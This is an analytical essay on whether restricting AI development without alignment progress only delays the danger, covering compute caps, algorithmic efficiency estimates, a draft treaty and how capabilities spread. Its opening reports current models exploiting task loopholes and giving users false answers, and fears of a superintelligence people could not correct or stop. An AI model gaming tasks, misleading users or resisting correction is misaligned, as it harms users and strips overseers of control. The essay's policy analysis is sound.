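# Whether restricting AI without alignment progress only postpones the danger

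## The argument that restriction only buys time

Much of the concern about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is about misalignment. Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue the goals its developers intend; a misaligned system pursues others. Mild cases are already common. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites current models that exploit loopholes in their tasks and give users false answers, despite their developers' best efforts. People fear a misaligned superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, because they might be unable to correct or stop it once it was running.

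Developers can respond to the danger from AI by looking for a technical solution to alignment and waiting to build until they have it. People can also decline to build dangerous AI systems, or restrict how they are built and used, whether or not a solution is in sight. The usual objection to this second approach is that it only buys time. On this view, chips get cheaper, algorithms improve, and more people become able to build the systems, so the restriction eventually ends with the danger still there. If the strongest form of this objection is right, delay has drawbacks and no benefit.

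The case for not building a technology has a history well outside the debate about superintelligence. In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) wrote about more ordinary software, including the tools courts use to score how likely a defendant is to miss a hearing. They described a "solutionism trap": failing to see that the best answer to a problem may involve no technology. A computer scientist who wants a fair score starts with the score and gradually models more of the courtroom around it, and so never asks whether to build the tool at all. Selbst and colleagues would ask that first, comparing the tool with what judges already do and with policies that make it unnecessary, such as releasing people charged with nonviolent crimes by default. They conclude that it is sometimes right to shelve the technical fix.

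That advice works well for a county deciding whether to use court software. If the county declines, its defendants are not affected by the tool, even if the county next door buys it. But a single builder of superintelligence anywhere could endanger everyone, so one actor's refusal to build it does little to protect anyone. This is why the argument that restriction only buys time has force here.

### Pauses, moratoria and two kinds of hazard

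A restriction is any rule or pledge that limits building, training or deploying AI systems, whether it comes from a company, a state or a treaty. A pause is a restriction with an expected end, after which development resumes by default. A moratorium stays in force until someone decides to lift it. Usage varies, and *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) separates the two mainly by length, with a pause lasting months to years and a moratorium lasting years or longer. But whether development resumes by default matters more than the length. Either can lapse, which means that it ends by expiry, withdrawal, repeal or evasion before anyone has dealt with the danger.

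Delay affects two kinds of danger from AI differently. State hazard accrues for each month that an AI system of a given capability exists or is in use, for instance because criminals might use it in an attack. Step hazard comes from moving to a more capable system, per unit of capability gained, for instance because a newly trained model turns out to have abilities and goals that nobody foresaw. Delaying a system by a year spares the world a year of its state hazard. The step hazard stays the same unless the conditions under which the system is built have changed. People who say that restriction only buys time are treating the danger of superintelligence as almost entirely step hazard.

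### Item 4 of "AGI Ruin"

The best-known statement of the reply is Eliezer Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022), which lists reasons to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) to kill everyone. AGI usually means AI that performs at human level across all cognitive domains. Yudkowsky is a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Barnett, Scher and their co-authors also work, so their agreement with him is not independent evidence.

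In item 4, Yudkowsky responds to people who propose simply deciding not to build AGI. He writes that graphics processors (GPUs), the chips on which developers train AI, are everywhere, and that researchers keep improving and publishing the algorithms. Two years after the leading actor has the capability to destroy the world, he writes, five other actors will have it too. Over time, increasingly weak actors with a shrinking share of the world's computing power become able to build AGI. He concludes that if all the powerful actors refrain together, that "just delays this time limit".

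In the same sentence, Yudkowsky makes an exception: the limit lifts if progress in computer hardware and in computer software both come to "complete severe halts across the whole Earth". On his view, both halts are necessary. If only hardware progress stopped, better algorithms would keep reducing the compute (the computing power for training or running AI, counted in single arithmetic operations, or FLOP) that a dangerous system requires. More people would also become able to afford the same training run if algorithms stopped improving but chips kept getting cheaper and more plentiful.

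The figures in item 4, two years and five actors, deserve less weight than the mechanism. Yudkowsky does not derive them, and in neighbouring items he puts the time before somebody else destroys the world at six months, one year or three years.

In item 3, Yudkowsky says that alignment has to work on the "first critical try", since a failure at a dangerous level of intelligence leaves nobody to try again. In item 4 he adds a deadline. This item explains why time is short, but it doesn't show that time is worthless, and Yudkowsky plainly thinks time is worth having. In his preamble he denies that alignment is impossible in principle, and says that none of the difficulties would be beyond human science given a hundred years and unlimited retries.

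In March 2023, less than a year later, he called in TIME magazine for a worldwide shutdown of work on the most capable AI systems. This looks like a reversal only if the second half of item 4 is ignored. The article, which *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (2023) quotes at length, responded to an open letter that asked for a six-month pause. Yudkowsky thought that making superhuman intelligence safe could easily take thirty years or more. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large new training runs, with no exemption for governments or militaries. States would track every GPU sold and be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. They would also cap the compute anyone may use in training, and lower the cap as algorithms became more efficient.

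These demands fit item 4 closely. Worldwide scope deals with the other actors, an indefinite term deals with expiry, and the falling cap deals with better algorithms. Yudkowsky had described in 2022 what happens when the big players merely abstain, but in 2023 he asked for something near the exception. He did not predict that he would get it, and wrote that if such a policy came about, he and his partner would say a miracle had happened.

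A falling cap on training compute does not stop software progress, so it has to keep falling to offset it. Scher and colleagues estimate that the operations needed to reach a given capability have historically fallen by a factor of three each year. Their draft treaty forbids training runs above 10²⁴ operations and requires monitoring of those above 10²². A cap that started at 10²⁴ and fell at that rate would be 10²⁴ ÷ 3⁵, or about 4 × 10²¹, after five years, which is below the monitoring threshold. The draft therefore also prohibits research into better algorithms, on the ground that limiting only compute or only algorithms lets capability grow through the other.

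Even this falls short of a complete halt. *Why a research ban?*, a page on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, concedes that no law can stop scientists from thinking about efficient algorithms in private, and claims only that research would slow down a lot if it were illegal. The draft treaty leaves the chip supply chain in place and tracks the chips it produces. By the reasoning of item 4, the most detailed shutdown plan available would therefore extend the time limit, perhaps by decades, but not remove it. Scher and colleagues more or less accept this. They want the halt to last as long as necessary but admit that this may not be practical, given covert state projects and countries that don't join.

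### The technological completion conjecture

Bostrom (2009) proposed an older, more general form of this idea in *The Future of Humanity*, called the technological completion conjecture. He conjectured that if scientific and technological development efforts "do not effectively cease", people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that any possible technology could provide.

His reason is that general progress eventually makes neglected research easy, so funding choices only change when a capability arrives. Suppose governments underfund one line of research for fifty years. Instruments and theory improve in the meantime, until a tiny effort finishes what once required a huge one, or somebody reaches the same capability by an indirect path.

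Bostrom allowed that the conjecture could be false in two ways. Some capability might be unattainable however long people tried, or some capability might depend on a technology that people could develop but never do, even while science in general continues. A permanent ban on superintelligence in a world where science stayed active would be a counterexample of the second kind. The conjecture therefore expresses an expectation that such a ban will fail, but cannot by itself prove that it must.

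The condition in the conjecture is far stricter than the exception in item 4. Yudkowsky would drop the time limit if progress in computer hardware and software stopped. On Bostrom's view, that would not be enough while physics, mathematics and neuroscience continued, because one of them might provide another route to the same capability. Scher and colleagues worry more concretely that some approach other than deep learning, the technique behind current AI, might need so little compute that limits on chips would not stop it.

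The conjecture is weaker in other respects than people tend to assume. It contains no dates, and it concerns what people become able to do. Bostrom adds that having a capability does not mean anyone will use it in a particular way, or at all. He also allows that the results may depend on the order in which technologies arrive and on the laws and institutions around them. Someone could accept the conjecture and still think that fifty years of delay would greatly improve humanity's chances.

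### The four premises

The argument has four premises, reconstructed here from what Yudkowsky and Bostrom say and assume, because neither sets it out step by step.

1. The compute needed to build a dangerous AI system falls over time.
2. As it falls, more actors become able to build one.
3. Restrictions lapse.
4. Without progress in alignment, building is as dangerous later as it is now.

Premises 1 and 2, the explicit part of item 4, have support from people who are not arguing about extinction. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown describe how cheaper hardware and better algorithms together reduce the cost of training a model to a given performance. One result is an "access effect", in which a growing number of actors can afford that performance. However, these trends depend on research and may not continue if that research is banned.

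Premise 3, that restrictions lapse, is a claim about politics and enforcement. Item 4 only implies it, in the claim that joint restraint "just delays" things. Premise 4 is even harder to notice because it sounds like a truism. Without new knowledge, nobody will be able to align a system in twenty years that nobody can align today, but the danger of building it also depends on who builds it, how carefully, and the state of the rest of the world at the time. These can change for better or worse even if alignment research makes no progress. If the eventual builder is one of the weaker actors in item 4, working in secret and in a hurry, the later attempt could be more dangerous.

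### A weak conclusion and a strong one

"It only delays the danger" can mean that delay does not remove the risk or, more strongly, that delay does not even reduce it. People move from the weaker claim to the stronger one without noticing because the word "only" fits both.

The weak conclusion is that some risk remains despite the restriction. This follows if there is any chance that the restriction lapses and someone then builds the restricted AI, and any chance that the result is a catastrophe. Hardly anyone disputes this, even among the people who draft treaties to halt AI.

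The strong conclusion requires the total risk to be exactly the same with and without a restriction. Let *B* be the chance that somebody builds a dangerous system within the period under consideration, and *p* the chance that building it ends in catastrophe. The total risk is *B* × *p*. Suppose, with invented figures, that *p* is 50 per cent and that somebody is sure to build such a system in year 5 without a restriction, or in year 25 with one. Over an unlimited period the risk is 50 per cent either way, so the strong conclusion follows from these assumptions.

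Weakening either of two assumptions lowers the total risk. If building is slightly less dangerous in year 25 than in year 5, contrary to premise 4, so that *p* is 40 per cent, the total risk drops to 40 per cent. If *p* stays at 50 per cent but the moratorium has a one-in-five chance of holding permanently, contrary to premise 3, the total risk is also 40 per cent, since 0.8 × 50 = 40.

The strong conclusion depends on premises 1 and 2, on falling compute and spreading ability, because it requires that somebody will certainly build once a ban ends. As things stand, the leading companies very probably would go straight back to work. But if the compute needed stopped falling, or if it fell while the chips and know-how stayed in the same few hands, only a few actors could build, and they might have changed their minds. Suppose three actors are able to build and each independently has a 5 per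 cent chance of doing so. The chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.95³, about 14 per cent. With fifty such actors it is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, about 92 per cent. Independence is a crude assumption, since real actors watch one another, but the chance still rises with the number of actors. The spread of ability therefore makes it close to certain that somebody will build, whatever the present leaders come to think.

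The argument also depends on counting risk over an unlimited period. If we count only the next twenty years, the example compares a 50 per cent risk with none. A restriction with a 2 per cent chance of lapsing each year is sure to lapse eventually, but there is a 36 per cent chance that it will still be in force after fifty years. The choice of period is partly a question of values. The date of a catastrophe matters to anyone who gives weight to the people alive now, or to the lives people would live before it, but not to someone who cares only about whether humanity survives in the end.

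Even the most committed advocates of a long halt do not claim that restriction always just postpones the danger. Scher and colleagues write that a pause of, say, five years "might reduce risk substantially" compared with the current race, but warn that it might not be enough. However, they expect people to use those years for alignment research, so their judgement does not cover the harder case in which that research yields nothing.

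## How better algorithms weaken limits on computing power

Falling compute requirements matter most for caps on the number of operations anyone may use to train a model. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, favour such a cap because regulators can count operations and step in before a dangerous model exists. Tests of a finished model come later and can miss dangers nobody thought to test for. But Al Ramiah and colleagues concede that better model designs and training methods would soon make any fixed limit outdated.

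Suppose a dangerous system would take *C* operations to train today, and the law caps training runs at *K*. Algorithmic efficiency is the capability that a given amount of compute yields. If it improves *g*-fold each year, the same system needs *C* ÷ *g* operations next year and *C* ÷ *g*ᵗ after *t* years. The cap stops binding once that number has fallen to *K*, which happens after

*T* = ln(*C* ÷ *K*) ÷ ln(*g*) years.

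A cap a thousand times lower than *C* lasts about 6.3 years if efficiency improves threefold a year, 3.9 years at sixfold, 2.5 years at sixteenfold and 1.7 years at sixtyfold. All four rates come from published estimates. A much stricter cap lasts only somewhat longer, because *T* grows with the logarithm of the ratio of *C* to the cap. Making the cap another ten times lower adds 2.1 years at threefold a year and about seven months at sixtyfold.

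Nobody knows *C*, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge. They set their draft treaty's cap low, at 10²⁴ operations, because setting it too high could be disastrous. If *C* is 10²⁷, their cap has the thousandfold margin of the example, but if *C* is 10²⁵, the margin is only tenfold, and algorithms improving threefold a year would erase it in about two years. Developers had already used about 4 × 10²⁴ operations on DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, without producing superintelligence, which suggests a lower bound for *C* in 2025 but no upper bound.

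Cheaper chips reduce the cost of breaking the cap, but they do not change *T*, because the cap limits operations rather than spending. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that operations per dollar improve about 1.3-fold a year. With a threefold yearly gain from algorithms as well, the price of training a given system would fall almost fourfold each year.

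### Estimates of the rate

In an early measurement at the AI company OpenAI, Hernandez and Brown (*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, 2020) found that the number of operations needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, had fallen 44-fold by 2019, or about 1.7-fold a year.

For language models, the standard reference is *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), whose lead author was Anson Ho of the research group Epoch AI. Ho's team started from a formula for a model's prediction error, *E* + *A*/*N*ᵅ + *B*/*D*ᵝ, where *N* is the size of the model, *D* is the amount of training text and the other letters are constants. They then made *N* and *D* count for more each year, so that a newer model is treated like an older one that was larger or trained on more text. They fitted this formula to models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed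 for a given performance fell about threefold a year.

That estimate covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. It also falsely assumes that every developer has equally good methods at any given time. In Epoch AI's 2026 essay *The least understood driver of AI progress*, one of the people who produced the threefold figure calls this objection potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal", because correcting for it might make the estimated rate of progress as much as nine times slower.

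Benchmarks, the standard tests for AI models, go out of use within a few years because models start getting everything right. To get around this, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined results from 38 benchmarks and 179 models into a single scale of capability. They assumed that capability equals *k* × ln(compute) + *b*, where *k* measures how much extra compute helps and *b* measures the quality of the methods. They estimated *k* from three generations of Llama, Meta's family of open models, because each generation contains models of different sizes trained in the same way. The average *k* was 0.168, and *b* rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

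The weak point is *k*, which is estimated from only twelve models. Using Llama 2 alone gives fourfold progress a year, while using Llama 3.1 alone gives twentyfold, and Ho and colleagues could not explain the difference. With statistical error included, their estimates range from 1-fold (no progress) to 50-fold.

The highest figure comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) paper by Aaron Scher. For a given score on an index of ten benchmarks, Scher listed each model that reached the score with less compute than any earlier model. The slope of a line through those models gives the rate of progress at that score. Across a range of scores, using models from 2023 to 2025, the median rate was sixteenfold a year and the weighted average was about sixtyfold.

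*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* has a title that overstates Scher's own estimate, which is about 20-fold a year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true rate lies between 2-fold and 200-fold. The slopes for individual scores ranged from 2-fold to 30,000-fold. A critic in the comments thought this spread was a sign that the method was unreliable, and suspected that two wastefully trained models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, had driven the result. When Scher removed both, the average fell to 44-fold but the median stayed at 16-fold, and the critic withdrew the point about the two models. Other objections remain, including that developers of recent models are more likely to have tuned them to the benchmarks. The critic still agreed that 3-fold was too low for this kind of progress, and predicted that the computing power needed to reach a given capability would fall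 roughly 13-fold over the following year.

The essay from Epoch AI gives the most recent estimate, about tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent interval from twofold to 50-fold. Unlike the threefold figure, this estimate includes post-training, the later stages in which developers teach a model to reason and follow instructions. The author acknowledges that they might give a different number on another day.

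| Estimate | Central rate per year | Range | How long a cap at *C* ÷ 1,000 lasts, across the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 3× | 1.5× to 64× | 17 years to 1.7 years |
| Ho and colleagues | 6× | 1× to 50× | for ever to 1.8 years |
| MIRI | 20× | 2× to 200× | 10 years to 1.3 years |
| Epoch AI | 10× | 2× to 50× | 10 years to 1.8 years |

The range given for the threefold figure is Epoch AI's recalculation with newer data. These estimates share authors, data on training compute and some assumptions, so their agreement that progress is fast is weaker evidence than agreement among four independent estimates would be. I would not plan around any single row, but a government that set a cap expecting it to last a decade would be relying on the slow end of nearly every range.

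### Catching up with a capability and reaching it first

Scher's figure measures catch-up progress, which is how quickly the compute needed to reach a capability falls after somebody first reaches it. Frontier progress is the rate at which better algorithms push the best systems beyond what anyone has achieved. It is much harder to measure because it depends on a counterfactual. To know how much more efficient 2025 methods are than 2012 methods at the frontier, somebody would have had to use 2012 methods with a 2025 budget.

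Developers catching up with an existing model have some advantages over those who built it. They know from the start that the goal is achievable, and they can train a small model on the output of a large one, a technique called distillation. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of the capabilities of an older language model, BERT, using 3 per cent of the training compute. But distillation needs a stronger model to copy. If the largest training run so far used 10²⁵ operations, distillation lets developers reach the resulting capability with less compute, but not exceed it.

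The right rate to use in the formula depends on whether everyone obeys the cap. If everyone in the world does, nobody has a superintelligence to copy, so the time until someone can build the first one depends on frontier progress, and sixtyfold a year is probably the wrong rate. If one developer ignores the cap and builds a superintelligence, catch-up rates become relevant to everyone else, including people who can train only small models. A cap can therefore lose its effect much faster if even a single project escapes it.

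### Whether a cap would also slow the research

The formula treats *g* as fixed, but a cap on compute might lower it, because researchers need compute to find better algorithms. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) notes that more compute lets them test more ideas.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found a stronger link. They trained small language models while adding or removing well-known improvements. Most of these reduced the computing power needed by less than a factor of two, and all of them together reduced it by less than a factor of ten, far short of the 22,000-fold gain that the threefold rate implies for 2012 to 2023.

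The missing gains seem to come from improvements that work better at larger scale. Gundlach and colleagues compared the transformer, the design behind current language models, with the LSTM, the design it replaced. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. Projecting this trend to the amounts of compute used by notable models in 2023 gives an early transformer a 352-fold advantage. A better rule for dividing compute between model size and training text, called Chinchilla scaling, adds a factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes account for 88 per cent of the gains that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct. All the reconstructed gains together come to 3,360-fold, or about 2.1-fold a year.

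On this account, much of the progress that seemed to come from a steady stream of inventions came from just two, whose value rose as training budgets grew fourfold a year. If budgets stopped growing, that source of progress would stop too. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at a tiny budget of 10¹⁶ operations, efficiency may have risen only about 20-fold in a decade, or 1.35-fold a year. At that rate, a thousandfold margin would last 23 years. This is an extreme case, since the draft treaty's cap is a hundred million times higher, and developers working just under it would already have most of the transformer's advantage. But they would lose the extra benefit of growing further and the chance to discover which new ideas work well at scales above the cap.

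Small experiments can mislead researchers. The scaling rule that preceded Chinchilla gave too little weight to training text, partly because it was based on models that were too small. Under a strict cap on computing power, people might keep believing mistakes like that for years.

However, Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiment above about 10¹⁸ operations, and their conclusions about 2023 depend on extending the curves by several orders of magnitude. They also ran no experiments on data, which Epoch AI thinks explains a large part of recent progress. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. At tenfold a year, efficiency would have improved a millionfold in that time, yet the two models' designs are not that different. Developers have also replaced raw web pages with filtered and machine-written text. If better data is responsible for the gains, a cap that slows work on algorithms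 could leave much of *g* unaffected.

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) offers more direct evidence that research would continue under a cap. Barnett listed 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated the compute used for each original paper. About half would have been possible if nobody had been allowed more operations than it took to train GPT-2, or more than eight H100s, Nvidia's data-centre chips. The experiments in the transformer paper took about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations in total, on a single machine with eight older chips. A quarter of the innovations needed almost no operations, because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics.

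Barnett counted only the experiments that researchers published, so the total compute used, including on failed experiments, was higher. A commenter on *Algorithmic Improvement Is Probably Faster Than Scaling Now*, an online forum post, argues that most of these innovations would never have happened if compute had stayed expensive, since papers leave out the trial and error behind them. Barnett also counts every innovation equally, whether it saved 5 per cent or 99 per cent. The compute that innovations require has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. If that continued to 2028, the median for innovations that need substantial compute would be 10²⁴ operations, and a cap around that level might start to hinder them.

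These results conflict less than they seem to. Inventing the transformer took little compute, so a cap would not have prevented it, but someone limited to small experiments would have seen an eightfold advantage rather than one in the hundreds. I think that a cap would lower *g*, but not to 1, and that nobody knows by how much. All the evidence comes from years when leading developers had plenty of compute. Researchers with little compute would probably look harder for methods that need little, and those methods weaken a cap.

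People may also use AI models to do this research, since a cap on training leaves them free to run the models they already have. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes algorithmic research as intellectual work that developers may automate relatively early. If efficiency gains sped up from threefold to ninefold a year, any cap would last half as long.

Whether AI systems doing research could speed up algorithmic progress much further depends on the same question about scale. If the big gains come only with bigger training runs, a million AI researchers under a cap would face the same limit as human ones. The essay from Epoch AI leans this way, but its author still gives about a 15 per cent chance to a 100,000-fold gain within one year of automating AI research. At that rate, a thousandfold margin would be used up in about seven months. Scher and colleagues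 take this as a reason to halt early. Once models can do much of AI research, controlling training is not enough, and inspectors would also have to control what people run on their chips, which is far more invasive.

### The draft treaty's answer to erosion

The draft treaty requires approval and monitoring for training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations. To make these thresholds checkable, it also bans keeping more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues call the treaty's numbers their best guesses.

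Members could change the thresholds after the treaty came into force. The draft gives control to a small council, at first just the United States and China, partly so that few parties have to agree to a change. Changes would need to be quick, and lowering the cap would not be enough, because better algorithms also reduce the number of chips needed for secret misuse at the same rate. If algorithms improved threefold a year, keeping the original margin would mean cutting the limit from 16 chips to about five after one year and to less than one after three. Scher and colleagues recognize that ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous. They doubt that anyone could monitor those computers and think it would be wrong to try.

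Somebody must also decide how far to lower the thresholds. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest a standing panel of experts, guided by broad tests of capability, that would lower the cap when a model matches an earlier level of performance with less compute. They point to the European Union's AI Act, which lets the European Commission update the Act's compute threshold without a full vote of Parliament. But such a panel can only respond to progress it knows about. A team that found a tenfold improvement and kept it secret would effectively have ten times the compute that the cap allows.

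The draft treaty's ban on algorithm research partly guards against sudden jumps in efficiency. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut compute requirements 7.2-fold, equal to about two years of normal progress. A jump like that could make the treaty's thresholds unsafe without even the warning that smooth progress would give members.

### Policing ideas instead of chips

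Research is much harder to police than chips. AI chips are expensive and specialised, they come from a concentrated supply chain, and frontier training takes thousands of them. A new algorithm can fit on a few pages, and copying it costs nothing. The problem is worse for the draft treaty Barnett helped to write, which would let people own 16 H100s without monitoring. By Barnett's figures, eight would have been enough for half of the innovations he studied.

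Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea". Their main reply is that probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI. Governments could interview these people, protect whistleblowers and use ordinary intelligence gathering. Inspectors would also check that approved training runs use only methods from a permitted list, and would treat an unfamiliar method as evidence of forbidden research. They cite limits on nuclear and chemical weapons research as precedents.

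I find this partly convincing. The permitted list is the strongest element because it applies when an idea has to be run on a large number of chips. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, researchers often cannot tell whether an idea works until they try it at scale, which requires either a monitored facility or a hidden one. The count of experts is weaker because it describes the present, and it would mean little once AI systems could do the same research for anyone with a few chips. The permitted list also would not catch someone who develops a method in private and waits for the treaty to end.

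But the research limits do not have to work perfectly to be useful. If they slowed algorithmic progress from threefold to 1.5-fold a year, a thousandfold margin would last 17 years instead of 6.3, and at 1.2-fold it would last 38. A single secret breakthrough on the scale of the transformer would shorten the 17 years by almost five, and under such a treaty the inspectors might not learn of it until someone used it.

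## How the ability to build dangerous systems spreads

In the earlier example with three and then fifty cautious actors, the chance that somebody builds rose steeply with their number. In general, if each of *N* actors builds with probability *p* in a given year, independently of the others, the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ.

Here 1 − *p* is the chance that one actor refrains, and raising it to the power *N* gives the chance that all *N* actors refrain. If *p* is 2 per cent a year, the chance that somebody builds in a given year is 6 per cent with three actors and 45 per cent with thirty. Over ten years, those chances rise to 45 per cent and 99.8 per cent.

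These figures change if the actors' choices are correlated. Suppose that in nine years out of ten a shared norm holds and nobody builds, while in the tenth it breaks down and each actor has a 20 per cent chance of building. Each actor's average is still 2 per cent, but the chance that somebody builds in a given year is now about 5 per cent with three actors and only 10 per cent with thirty. If all the actors always made the same choice, it would be 2 per cent however many there were. As more actors gain the ability to build, restraint that everyone keeps for the same reason is therefore much more likely to hold than restraint that depends on each actor deciding separately.

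Correlation can also raise the risk. Some actors might build because the others have stopped and the prize for coming first has grown. In the extreme case, where no two actors build in the same year, their separate chances add up to 60 per cent for thirty actors. In a race, *p* may also rise with *N*, because each new competitor makes the others more afraid of losing.

*N* can grow quickly. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it scored 150 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, higher than any other developer's model. By late April 2026, according to Epoch AI's data, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese companies Moonshot and Alibaba had all matched or passed that score. The number of developers at that level had risen from one to at least six in under nine months, although the scores have error margins of several points. If GPT-5 had been a system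 that could kill everyone, and *p* were 2 per cent, the annual chance of somebody building one would have risen from 2 to 11 per cent.

### The channels

Developers learn from published methods, and sometimes just from the news that something works. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives the example of AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts protein shapes. A small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months, despite limited public information. After OpenAI released o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering, several other developers had reasoning models within months, some trained with several times less compute. Companies now disclose less. A Fudan University analysis of Stanford's 2026 AI Index reports that developers' average score on a transparency index fell from 58 to 40. That should slow copying, but the AlphaFold case suggests that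 a lack of published detail may delay rivals by months rather than years.

Staff who change jobs take unpublished knowledge with them, including which experiments failed. Epoch AI notes that some researchers have moved from OpenAI to Mistral, a smaller French company, but that others move to the leading companies, which pay more. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for the cost of living. A restriction could reverse the movement towards the leading companies, because researchers whose work became illegal in one country might take it to another.

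Somebody could also steal a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. A thief with enough chips could run the model immediately, without paying for training and without any of the developer's safeguards. Published estimates of how far followers lag behind leaders cannot account for this, because they compare models that companies have announced, and a thief has good reason to keep the theft secret. Stolen weights do not include the training data, code and experience needed to build the next model, though a thief could train the stolen model further.

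Followers can get some of the same benefit legally, or at least more openly, by distilling a leader's models. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with its Claude models. Fast Company Middle East reports that one actor allegedly prompted Google's Gemini more than 100,000 times to copy its abilities. Epoch AI roughly estimates that distillation makes a follower's compute several times more effective. Small copies lose much of the original's ability, however. On a test of very hard science questions, DeepSeek-R1 scored 71.5 per cent, while a distilled copy with 32 billion parameters scored 62.1 per cent and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8 per cent.

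It is unclear how much distillation has helped recent followers. In July 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3, which ranked third on a widely used index of model quality. *Kimi K3*, an article in the newsletter Interconnects, argues that distillation contributed relatively little and that Moonshot succeeded mostly by scaling up known methods. If so, a competent follower could keep up even if leaders withheld their best models from the public.

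Open-weight release is the widest channel. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download, run and modify the model. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) points out that users can then remove the safeguards and the developer cannot withdraw the copies. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, one such model, GLM-5.3, turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes. This channel depends on decisions by a handful of companies, and their policies change. Meta once championed open release but has since moved towards closed models, while Baidu moved towards open release after DeepSeek's success.

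Finally, better hardware and the better algorithms described above make it cheaper to run a model of a given quality. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the price per token (a short piece of text) at equal performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. An August 2025 Epoch AI analysis (copied on Longterm Wiki) found that a single gaming chip costing under $2,500 could run models as good as the best ones from six to twelve months earlier. Epoch AI warns that the real lag may be longer, because developers of small models are more likely to tune them to do well on the tests used to measure performance.

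### How far behind the followers are

The most detailed comparison is AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026. AISI tested GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model from June, on 70 hacking tasks of varying difficulty. It did about as well as the best closed models of February, four months earlier. In a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a closed model from the previous November. AISI's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), put the same model's overall capabilities at the level of GPT-5.2, which came out in December 2025.

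| Follower and leader | Lag | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight and closed models, overall | 4 months on average since January 2026 | Epoch AI, May 2026 |
| Open-weight and closed models, cyber | 4 to 7 months | AISI, July 2026 |
| Open-weight and closed models, cyber | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI, October 2026 |
| GLM-5.2 and the US frontier, overall | about 6 months | CAISI, July 2026 |
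| Chinese and US models, overall | 7 months on average since 2023, ranging from 4 to 14 | Epoch AI, data to December 2025 |
| Models on one gaming chip and the frontier | 6 to 12 months | Epoch AI's archived analysis, August 2025 |

It is hard to tell whether the gap between open and closed models is closing. AISI's estimate of the lag in cyber ability has fallen from the 6 to 10 months it measured through most of 2025, but Epoch AI's later result is at the upper end of AISI's new range. Two closed models made unusually large jumps in hacking ability in April 2026, and AISI warned that its result did not predict whether open models would match them.

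How far China appears to trail the United States in AI depends on which capabilities are measured. In May 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later, the Chinese model Kimi K3 rivalled the leading American models on key benchmarks, which Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) presented as a sign of how quickly an American lead can shrink. But AISI and CAISI then tested the model's ability to exploit flaws in Google's Chrome browser. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that it fell far short of the leading American models and could not solve the hardest levels. Amodei's estimate may well have been right for those cyber capabilities.

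Public benchmarks probably make followers generally look closer to the leaders than they are. The online post *How far behind are open models?* compared them with private tests, which developers cannot prepare for, and concluded that public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Some headline figures measure the gap in scores rather than in time. Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* (2026) quotes the AI Index's finding that the best American model led by 2.7 per cent in March. A gap of a few per cent can still take many months to close.

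Even if the true lags are twice the four months in the table's first row, they are short compared with a moratorium meant to last decades. Yudkowsky guessed that five other actors would take two years to catch up, which now looks slow for ordinary capabilities.

### Using a model and building a better one

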